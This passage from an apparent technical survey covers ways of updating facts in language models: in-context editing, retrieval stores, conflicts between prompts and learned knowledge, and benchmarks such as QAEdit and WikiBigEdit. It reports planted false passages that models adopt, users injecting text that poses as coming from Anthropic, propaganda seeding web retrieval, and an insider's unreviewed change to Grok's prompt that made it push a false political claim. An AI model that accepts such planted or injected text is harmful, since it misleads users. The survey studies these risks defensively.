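Prompt: The Acropolis is in the city of Athens.

New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome.
Prompt: To climb the Eiffel Tower, you should fly to
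```

The Colosseum example is a "copy" demonstration, which repeats the new fact. Big Ben is an "update", where the new fact answers a differently worded prompt, and the Acropolis is a "retain", where the new fact is irrelevant and the old answer stands. The last pair contains the real edit and the real question. If f is the new fact, C the set of demonstrations and y\* the new answer, IKE aims for

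$$P(y^* \mid x, f, C) \text{ high if } x \text{ concerns } f, \qquad P(y \mid x, f, C) \approx P(y \mid x) \text{ otherwise}$$

The full prompt has 32 demonstrations, with copies, updates and retains in the ratio 1:3:4. A sentence encoder, a small pretrained network that turns text into vectors, picks the CounterFact records most similar to the new fact, and the closest ones go last.

Zheng and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, with the same lenient scoring as the ROME tests.

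| Model and method | New answer beats old | Same, reworded | Neighbours keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, new fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| OPT-175B, new fact alone in the prompt | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

Stating the new fact in the prompt without demonstrations harmed neighbouring facts far more than ROME did, and the harm was no smaller in a model with 175 billion weights. Retain demonstrations repair most of this harm. Without them, GPT-J's neighbour score fell to 11.5, and with randomly chosen demonstrations it was 45.0. Removing the update demonstrations cut the score for rewordings to 73.8, while removing the copy demonstrations made little difference.

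IKE also handles facts with dates better than ROME. Zheng and colleagues gave models a series of dated facts, for example that Obama was president in 2010, Trump in 2017 and Biden in 2021, and then asked about the oldest. The answer kept 88.0% of the probability it had right after that fact was added with IKE, but only 0.08% with ROME. The comparison favours IKE because its prompt still contained all the dated facts, but an operator's prompt can keep them too.

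A later rerun suggests that IKE is weakest on locality. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to zsRE facts in the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 and measured 99.6% edit success, 99.2% generality, 64.1% locality and 70.8% portability. MEND's portability on a model of the same family and size was close to zero. A model can use a fact in its prompt for further reasoning, which it often can't do with a fact written into a weight matrix.

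The demonstrations can also mislead the model. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* describes an edit that worked for the original question but failed for a paraphrase. In another case, IKE failed on both the original question and the paraphrase, probably because its retain examples included facts about languages when the edit was about a location. Replacing them with examples about locations fixed it.

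### Retrieval: keeping the facts in a store

IKE uses 32 demonstrations to edit one fact. This can't scale to thousands of facts, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and every extra word adds computation. Retrieval avoids this by adding only the relevant facts to each prompt.

To build the store, software saves each fact as text, together with a vector from an encoder. When a user asks a question, the encoder turns that into a vector q as well, and the software compares it with each stored vector d:

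$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The system then inserts the text of the best matches above the question, and the model answers from the combined prompt. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the model receives the question unchanged. Zheng and colleagues proposed this arrangement for IKE, and it gives perfect locality for every question that retrieves nothing.

The operator has to choose how similar a match must be, much like choosing GRACE's radius. Some systems avoid this choice by always inserting the top few matches, however poor. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak locality of earlier retrieval methods to this practice. Their system, KEDAS, adds a trained classifier that discards irrelevant matches. It also stores each fact in several forms, so that a fact about Microsoft's total assets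 can be found under "MSFT". KEDAS also trains LoRA matrices, so it isn't training-free, but an operator could store aliases without training anything.

Some questions need more than one entry. Tang and colleagues' test set includes pairs of facts such as a company's total assets (2 million) and total liabilities (1 million), followed by a question about its debt ratio. The search has to return both facts, and the model has to divide liabilities by assets to get 0.5. One method for such questions, MeLLo, breaks a question into steps and searches for each.

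Real documents are longer than one-sentence edits, and they can contradict each other. In 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced IKE's one-sentence facts with longer Wikipedia passages, changing the names to match the edit. The score for the edited question fell to 75, and to 65 without demonstrations. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even when the question is unambiguous, and a 2024 finding that models often ignore the contradiction and answer too confidently. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), every model tested did substantially worse when the prompt contained conflicting evidence. Small models such as Qwen3-8B, the kind someone might run on a phone, lost the most.

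### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Even if the search returns exactly the right sentence, the model may still give the answer it learned in training. Early measurements of how often this happens differ widely. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models kept their learned answer 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment but followed the supplied text 96% of the time in a 2024 experiment. The 2021 experiment swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the 2024 experiment used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The 2026 paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. An operator should therefore probably write a new fact as a coherent passage instead of changing one name in an old document.

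*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. For each of 3,629 questions about dated news events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer and one that didn't settle the question. Each tested model also answered every question without a passage, to establish what it already knew. The false passages work like the false facts in CounterFact, so the share of planted answers a model adopts roughly measures edit success for in-prompt edits.

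They compared several instructions. "Baseline" tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if the two conflict. "Verify" tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. The table gives the percentage of planted answers that each model adopted.

| Model | Events before cutoff, Baseline | Events before cutoff, Verify | Events after cutoff, Baseline | Events after cutoff, Verify |
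|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 | 60.9 |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most planted answers about events that their training data covered, but few about later events, where they had little knowledge that could contradict the passage. The Verify instruction made o4-mini more likely to give the planted answer about earlier events. Of 1,825 questions about those events, 976 switched to the planted answer and only 6 switched away, a net rise of 53 percentage points. This apparently happened because Verify told the model to answer from the passage as well as to check it.

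To separate the two, Lai and Huang ran a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. On 902 questions about events after the cutoff, five models adopted between 96.7% and 97.5% of the planted answers. Adding the check, as Verify does, lowered adoption in all five.

Verify also made models reject true passages. On earlier events, GPT-5.1's accuracy with a true passage fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. One question asked which caucus Representatives Greene and Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted one naming an invented "Freedom First Caucus".

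A better defence is to warn the model that the passage might be misleading and that its own knowledge takes precedence. When Lai and Huang did this, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 546 of the 552 questions where Verify had replaced a correct answer with the planted one. Accuracy with true passages about earlier events barely changed, but those passages mostly agreed with what the models had already learned.

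Correcting an outdated fact is a harder case, because the model's learned answer was once true. FutureBench's questions are about single dated events, so they don't test this directly. One model also wrote the passages and graded the answers, and the passages include no information about their source. The newest model tested is from November 2025. Still, the results suggest that operators should state in the prompt whether the supplied fact takes priority over the model's learned answer, and should test the prompt's exact wording on the exact model they use.

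There is some evidence that facts that change over time, which operators most need to update, are especially hard to override through the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, examines which properties of a fact predict whether text in the prompt can change a model's answer. The strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance was whether the fact was dynamic, meaning that it changes over time or is disputed.

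Models can also make the opposite error and follow the prompt when it is wrong. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A fact that an operator inserts can therefore leave a model's wrong answer in place or override a correct one.

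### Decoding methods that favour the prompt

Someone who controls how the model picks each token can push it towards the supplied text. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, once with the new fact c in the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$P_{new}(y) \propto \frac{P(y \mid c, x)^{1+\alpha}}{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where α sets the strength and x is the question. Suppose that a model without the fact gives "Joe Biden" a probability of 90% and "Donald Trump" 10%, and that adding the fact only shifts them to 60% and 40%. The model would still answer "Joe Biden". With α = 1, the two scores become 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6, so "Donald Trump" now has a probability of 80%.

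This needs no gradients, but it roughly doubles the computation and requires the model's full output probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get from a commercial product. It also amplifies a false or irrelevant sentence as readily as a true one. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticises existing methods in general for favouring either the prompt or the model's memory regardless of the case.

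Another approach is to strengthen the attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that seem to carry information from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which heads that had favoured the prompt switched to favouring the model's memory when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, so adjusting a single head is an unreliable way to enforce an edit.

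### What deployed products do about new events

Anthropic puts some recent facts into the system prompt of its Claude apps. The version of 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2025. It states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025, and instructs Claude not to mention this unless it is relevant to the user's query. This one-sentence instruction serves the same purpose as IKE's retain demonstrations.

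The same prompt has a longer notice about an event well after the cutoff. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored them on 1 July. The notice includes the dates, a link, an instruction to confirm the events if asked, and a warning that things may have changed since. It also states that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". A subject-relation-object triple can't hold any of this context. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prompts, found the same notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and interpreted it as a way to prevent wrong answers about the suspension.

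Facts like these temporarily fill gaps in a model's knowledge. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) explains that without the line about the president, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won in 2020. Opus 4.7 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2026, and Anthropic dropped the line from its prompt. The older Haiku 4.5 still needs its version of the line.

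The public record of these prompts is incomplete. Anthropic explains on its index page, *System prompts*, that for each current model it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish other versions, including those for chats with search. Prompt updates for the apps don't apply to the API, so a developer building on Haiku 4.5 has to supply recent facts separately. In September 2026, Willison also noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published text lacked blocks of instructions for particular features.

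For most recent events, companies rely on web search, a form of retrieval that uses the internet as its store. Anthropic tells users this in an update on its election safeguards. For the 2026 US midterms, it tested whether election questions triggered a search, using more than 600 variations of over 200 prompts.

That is worth testing, because web search can't help if the system doesn't run it. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, ChatGPT told a *Wired* journalist that it hadn't happened. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) concludes that the problem was the automated decision about when to search, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Perplexity, which advertises answers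 drawn from the web in real time, also denied the capture. A spokesman said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead it to use less computation on the answer.

When the search does run, these systems do well. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a separate test, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% when the researchers turned search off. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. Without the options, accuracy on a sample of questions was 16 to 17% lower on average.

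Most of the errors came from the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the chatbots failed to find relevant content in 38.8% of the 1,497 wrong answers and relied on a related source with different facts in another 32.7%. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language page that gave 10–12%. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

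Four chatbots that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% when the researchers made one detail in the question false. A user's mistake and an operator's edit are both text in the prompt that may contradict other evidence.

None of the company statements cited here mentions editing a deployed model's weights fact by fact.

### The Grok incident of May 2025

A prompt can be changed in seconds, and the change reaches every user at once. This went badly in May 2025 for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

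At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours that day, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these questions came from a baseball podcast asking for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. When asked why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. That reply fits what xAI later disclosed but is weak evidence by itself, because a model can generate a false account of its own prompt.

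xAI explained itself on X on Thursday night. In the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company called the change an unauthorised modification that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. It also admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI announced that it would

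- publish Grok's system prompts,
- add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and
- set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

xAI didn't disclose the wording of the change or name the people responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to them.

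As an edit, this failed on locality. The new instruction was in the prompt for every conversation, and Grok applied it to questions about baseball. A system prompt lacks the matching step that a memory beside the model has, so the model must judge whether an instruction is relevant, with only the wording to guide it. Anthropic's line about the election includes a condition on when to mention it, whereas the change to Grok's prompt either had no such condition or had one that didn't work. The content was bad, but even a true and harmless fact would have ruined the product if Grok had added it to every reply.

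The incident was also a failure of change control. One person could apparently alter what Grok told the public on a political subject without anyone else's approval. Review before release would have addressed that, and a basic locality test would have caught the unwarranted changes in Grok's answers. In such a test, the operator sends a few hundred ordinary questions to the model under both the old and new prompts and looks for answers that changed without reason. This takes little compute because changing a prompt requires none. The repair was easy for the same reason, since xAI only had to restore the earlier text.

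The episode fits a pattern. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025). Also in May, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and xAI didn't clarify whether the change of 14 May was responsible. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt in July, after the chatbot had called itself by that name. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If so, even an authorised change can have unintended effects.

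The July incident also exposed a gap in the transparency xAI had promised. xAI publishes a collection of Grok's prompts, but these help outsiders audit an edit only if they are the prompts actually in use. Willison found that a line blamed for the antisemitic replies, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, appeared nowhere in the collection's published history. xAI was copying prompts to the collection by hand, and he recommended automating this.

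### Who can write to the prompt or the store

Anyone who can add text to the prompt can attempt an edit. Users write part of every prompt, and Anthropic's instructions for Haiku 4.5 warn that a user might add text in tags that claims to come from Anthropic. Web search gives anyone with a website the same opportunity. Pro-Kremlin networks already publish propaganda in bulk, some of it written with generative AI, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though readers needed to treat some of the AI summaries above search results with more caution. An operator who keeps a private store of facts can restrict who writes to it, require a second person's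 approval and record the source of each entry. An operator who relies on the open web can only choose which sites to trust and how much.

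## Edited models on ordinary questions: the QAEdit and WikiBigEdit tests

An operator who edits a model cares about what it writes when someone asks it a question, but the field's usual tests measure something easier. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues took questions the models had answered wrongly, edited the models to correct those answers, and asked the questions again as an ordinary question-answering test would. Llama 2 got 38.5% of them right, averaged over six editing methods. Under the usual scoring, edits to these questions succeed about 96% of the time.

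### Correcting a model's own mistakes

The QAEdit benchmark contains 19,249 questions. Of these, 3,610 come from Google searches, 11,313 from trivia websites, and 4,326 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 added information that editing methods need but ordinary question sets lack, such as the subject ("Grete Stern") and a rewording ("Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?").

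Yang and colleagues put the questions to three models and kept only those each model got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions per model. Older benchmarks often skip this step, but a correct answer after an edit is no evidence that the method works if the model could already give it. Tang and colleagues, who built their own test from recent Chinese official statistics and company accounts, found that Llama 3.1 could already answer 22% of the questions in a zsRE sample, and DeepSeek's chat model 52%.

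The table gives edit success when each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model. FT-M fine-tunes a single layer, WISE trains additional weights, and the ROME results are for R-ROME, its repaired version.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, usual test | Llama 2 7B, realistic test | Mistral 7B, realistic test | Llama 3 8B, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 54.4 | not tested |
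| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |

These methods score nearly the same on the usual test, with GRACE and WISE near the top. Scores drop under the realistic test on the older benchmarks too, so the choice of questions explains little of the drop. Averaged over methods and models, edit success fell from 95.6% on the usual test to 43.8% on the realistic one for zsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% for CounterFact.

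### Four kinds of help

The usual test helps the model in four ways. Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and each word is one token.

In the usual test, the prompt is the question in exactly the words used for the edit, with nothing around it. Yang and colleagues put "Please answer the question:" before it and "A:" after it.

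**Teacher forcing.** Teacher forcing replaces each token the model writes with the correct one before the model continues, so an early mistake can't affect what comes after it. If x is the question, a the correct answer and â the model's choices, the usual test computes

$$\hat{a}_t = \arg\max_{a'} P(a' \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

whereas a model in use computes

$$\hat{a}_t = \arg\max_{a'} P(a' \mid x, \hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_{t-1})$$

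If the edited model's first choice is "Marie", that counts as a miss, but teacher forcing still inserts "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. Developers use this technique in training because it keeps learning stable, but nobody can supply the correct tokens when a user asks a question.

The usual test cuts the model's output to the number of tokens in the correct answer. In the realistic test, the model generates text until it produces a stopping point, such as a full stop or a new line.

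The usual score gives credit for partial matches, because it is the share of tokens that match. In the "Marie" example, two of the three tokens match, so the score is 67%, although a user would have read "Marie Curie". Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini judge each whole answer as correct or incorrect.

One edited model answered the Nobel question with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The usual test compares only the first three words with the expected answer, so this response scores 100%. The judge has instructions to reject repeated answers, so it marks this one wrong. That is harsh, since a user would still have found the right name. Other continuations are worse because they change the answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model began with the expected "April 1st" but continued "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

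Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 3,000 QAEdit questions, changing one condition at a time to find out how much each kind of help contributes. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction around the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
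| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of partial matches | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Answer ends where the model ends it | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Letting the answer end naturally lowers scores the most for every method except GRACE. The drop is even larger when the question is given without the instruction. ROME then falls from 95.4% to 47.8%, and FT-M from 100% to 20.2%. The instruction apparently helps edited models stop, though it makes the edit itself a little less reliable.

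GRACE fails earlier, at the prompt. It looks up its entries using the vector at the last token, and in the realistic prompt that token belongs to "A:" instead of the question. The vector presumably falls outside the stored radius, so the entry never applies. Most of the remaining 41.2% must come from teacher forcing, because the score drops to 3.6% when the model has to continue from its own output.

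ROME's final score of 55.6% is well below the 69.1% it scored on the full set of Llama 3 questions under what should be the same conditions. A random sample of 3,000 is too large for chance to explain that gap, so the sizes of the individual steps are less certain than their direction.

### A thousand edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then edited each model 1,000 times in a row, using questions that all three had answered incorrectly. Fine-tuning with FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%. The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average for all the other methods, but the results in its table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included, and about 2.8% without it. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%, and MEND scored zero. WISE scored 19.5% on Llama 2 and 7% or less on the other two models.

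FT-M led, but the edited models lost most of their unrelated answers. Locality was 7.2% on Llama 2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact, as an unedited model would, but learned about 2% of the new ones.

Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts at once, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama 3 at any batch size. In a smaller experiment, MEMIT wrote 100 facts in five batches of 20. Edits from the first batch worked well initially but got worse as later batches were added, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. An operator who checks only the latest batch would notice that new edits were working less well but miss the decline in earlier ones.

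These results cover three models with seven or eight billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024, so they can't settle how edits behave in the much larger models that companies deploy now. The tests don't include AlphaEdit or UltraEdit. Yang and colleagues also left out in-context editing because they were studying changes to the model itself, though they concede it may do better on such questions. The comparison also penalises methods when the model doesn't stop after giving the answer, even though their designers never asked for this and the edits specified only the answer.

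### Fine-tuning run the ordinary way

Some of the same researchers ran a retest in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). For all methods, they added an end marker to every target answer so that each edit also taught the model to stop. They also gave each method a batch size that suited it. MEMIT had scored zero on Mistral after 1,000 single zsRE edits. Under the new conditions it scored 24.3% after 3,000, which is still far too low for practical use.

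Their main subject was fine-tuning, which editing papers had long treated as a weak baseline. They found that the code in those papers trained the model on each fact until it was memorised and never returned to it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times. In one experiment, they split 1,000 zsRE facts into five groups and used FT-M to train Llama 3 on one group after another. By the end, the model recalled 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When they trained on all the facts together in repeated passes, it recalled at least 97% of every group.

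Repeated passes fixed the forgetting, but fixing the harm to general ability also required averaging gradients over several facts at a time. The search for the best place to train covered 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama 3. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect edit success, but the choice had a much larger effect on general ability and on how well the edits worked with reworded prompts. The researchers chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22, far above the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit.

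The resulting method, LocFT-BF, had the highest edit success on all three benchmarks and all three models after 3,000 edits. On zsRE in Llama 3 it scored 99.0%, compared with 66.7% for RLEdit, 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 34.9% for UltraEdit. The model's average on five general tasks fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 57.0. In a version of Qwen with a different architecture, where the researchers hadn't searched for the best layer, 1,000 QAEdit edits succeeded 96.3% of the time, but only 40.7% of the time when the questions were reworded.

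LocFT-BF also worked at larger scales. After 100,000 zsRE edits to a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, edit success was 99.8%, generality was 57.6%, and the general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. In the same study, UltraEdit and RLEdit lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000 edits, which suggests that UltraEdit's two million edits may also have damaged general ability.

*Fine-tuning Done Right* measures general ability instead of locality, so it doesn't show what happened to neighbouring facts, where fine-tuning has usually done badly. LocFT-BF avoids forgetting by training on all the facts together, so adding a correction means retraining on the whole accumulated set. At the reported 0.54 seconds per WikiBigEdit fact in Llama 3, retraining on 3,000 facts to add one more would take about 27 minutes. Operators can collect corrections and train less often, but the model stays wrong on those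 facts until the next run.

Fine-tuning is not a training-free edit, but these results weaken the case for avoiding it. AlphaEdit took 10 to 14 seconds per fact in the same comparison. Only UltraEdit was consistently faster than LocFT-BF, and it was much less reliable.

### How Wikidata changes became a test

CounterFact's facts are false and QAEdit's are mostly old, so neither resembles the stream of updates that a deployed model would need. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit from changes to Wikidata. Their software compares two Wikidata snapshots and selects new or changed triples. It drops ambiguous cases, such as a subject and relation with several possible objects, and GPT-3.5 turns the rest into questions. Another model rewords each question, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such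 as a pirate or a caveman. The software also pairs each change with a similar fact that did not change, to test locality.

The first version covers eight periods between February and July 2024 and contains 506,035 questions. The process is automatic, so anyone can extend the benchmark with later snapshots. Tang and colleagues object that this requires processing hundreds of gigabytes of data.

Wikidata volunteers add missing old facts as well as recording recent changes, so the benchmark includes questions such as "Who was the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám?", about a man who died in the twelfth century. Models did worst on recent facts and on obscure ones. Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved before any update, yet they also report accuracies between 41% and 50% at that stage. The two figures must use different scoring, and the higher accuracies probably include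 credit for partial matches. If so, the benchmark shares some of the faults that QAEdit exposed.

### Editing against retrieval and continual fine-tuning

Thede and colleagues tested ROME, R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE on five models with about seven or eight billion weights each. The first three caused Llama 2 to collapse within a few hundred updates. WISE did not, but after 10,000 updates the model answered no better than before editing.

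They compared these methods with two simpler approaches. In the retrieval system, software stored every question with its answer and put the two closest matches into the prompt. The other approach trained small LoRA matrices on each period's facts in turn. A variant merged the result back into the model after each period:

$$w_{merged} = 0.75\,w_{before} + 0.25\,w_{after}$$

The model therefore keeps only a quarter of each period's change, which slows learning but protects what it learned earlier. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3, averaged over all eight periods.

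| Approach | Edited question | Reworded | In a character's voice | Similar but unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 58.2 |

Retrieval won easily on the edited questions, partly because the store contained those exact questions, so its lead on reworded questions is more informative. Retrieval at most roughly doubled the time per answer. As the store grew, rewordings of older facts increasingly retrieved the wrong entries. Retrieval also helped little on questions that combine two facts. Plain LoRA training worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined, after which merging did better.

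The last column measures accuracy, so, like UltraEdit's specificity score, it isn't a strict test of locality. Accuracy rose by nine points with retrieval and eleven with merging, so both approaches changed many answers that an edit should leave alone.

Newer editing methods do better on these facts than the four that Thede and colleagues tried. *Fine-tuning Done Right* used 3,000 WikiBigEdit questions that none of its three models could answer beforehand and scored the answers realistically. The figures measure edit success.

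| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 10.8 | 12.5 | 31.0 |
| WISE | 30.3 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| RLEdit | 71.1 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| UltraEdit | 72.7 | 33.9 | 74.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

AlphaEdit and UltraEdit can work well on one model and badly on another of the same size, so an operator can't rely on published scores for a different model. Neither study compares LocFT-BF with retrieval under the same conditions. Both methods get nearly every edited question right, but retrieval needs no training run, and an operator can correct an entry in the store immediately.

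### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

A successful edit may not last, because developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task, and nothing in that training protects earlier edits. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared how well edited facts and facts from the original training survive fine-tuning. They chose 50 CounterFact facts that a model knew with confidence and edited the model until it had replaced every one with a false version. For comparison, they left another 100 known facts unedited. They then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data, after removing any text that contained important words from the facts.

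After Llama 3 was trained to follow instructions, 37.4% of the facts written by ROME survived, along with 63.4% of those added by fine-tuning one layer and 81.5% of those written by MALMEN, a relative of MEND that also trains a second network. About 82% of the unedited facts survived as well, and almost all of that loss happened during the edit rather than the later training.

In one example, further training removed an edit without restoring the original fact. GPT-2 XL correctly completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". After a ROME edit, the model answered "Apple" with a probability of 99.2%. Less than halfway through one pass of further training on new web text, that probability had fallen to 29.7%. After two passes, the most likely answer was "Intel", at 24.7%, and "Microsoft" was not among the top three.

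Wen and Zhang suggest that edited facts are fragile because they are stored in one or a few layers and come from a single wording, whereas ordinary facts appear in many forms in the training data. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, ROME's edits survived about as well as ordinary facts when only the layers above layer 40 were trained. But this restriction leaves the model less capacity to learn the new task, and it can't protect the edits if they occupy every layer.

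Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested larger numbers of edits across 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. Edits usually decayed, but the amount varied widely. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, LoRA training on common-sense questions cut edit success from 93.2% to 50.5%. Retraining all of GPT-J's weights after the same number of AlphaEdit edits cut success only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

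AlphaEdit's edits generally faded faster than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because AlphaEdit writes in directions that existing facts don't use, and later training can overwrite those directions with almost no harm to its own objective. The edits may also be too small to survive training, which moved the models' internal vectors much further than editing did.

They also report that training only the edited layers, or only the others, erases more edits than training every layer. That would mean freezing the edited layers doesn't protect the edits, contrary to what Wen and Zhang found. But the evidence is doubtful, because the edit success rates given for Llama 2 with all layers trained, 98.0% after 100 edits and 90.55% after 1,000, are identical to GPT-2 XL's in the main results. Llama 2 scores no more than 66% there under any form of training. Compared with those lower scores,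 training selected layers would have no clear advantage in removing edits. For now, an operator who fine-tunes an edited model should retest the edits, whichever layers the training changed.

### What compression does to an edit

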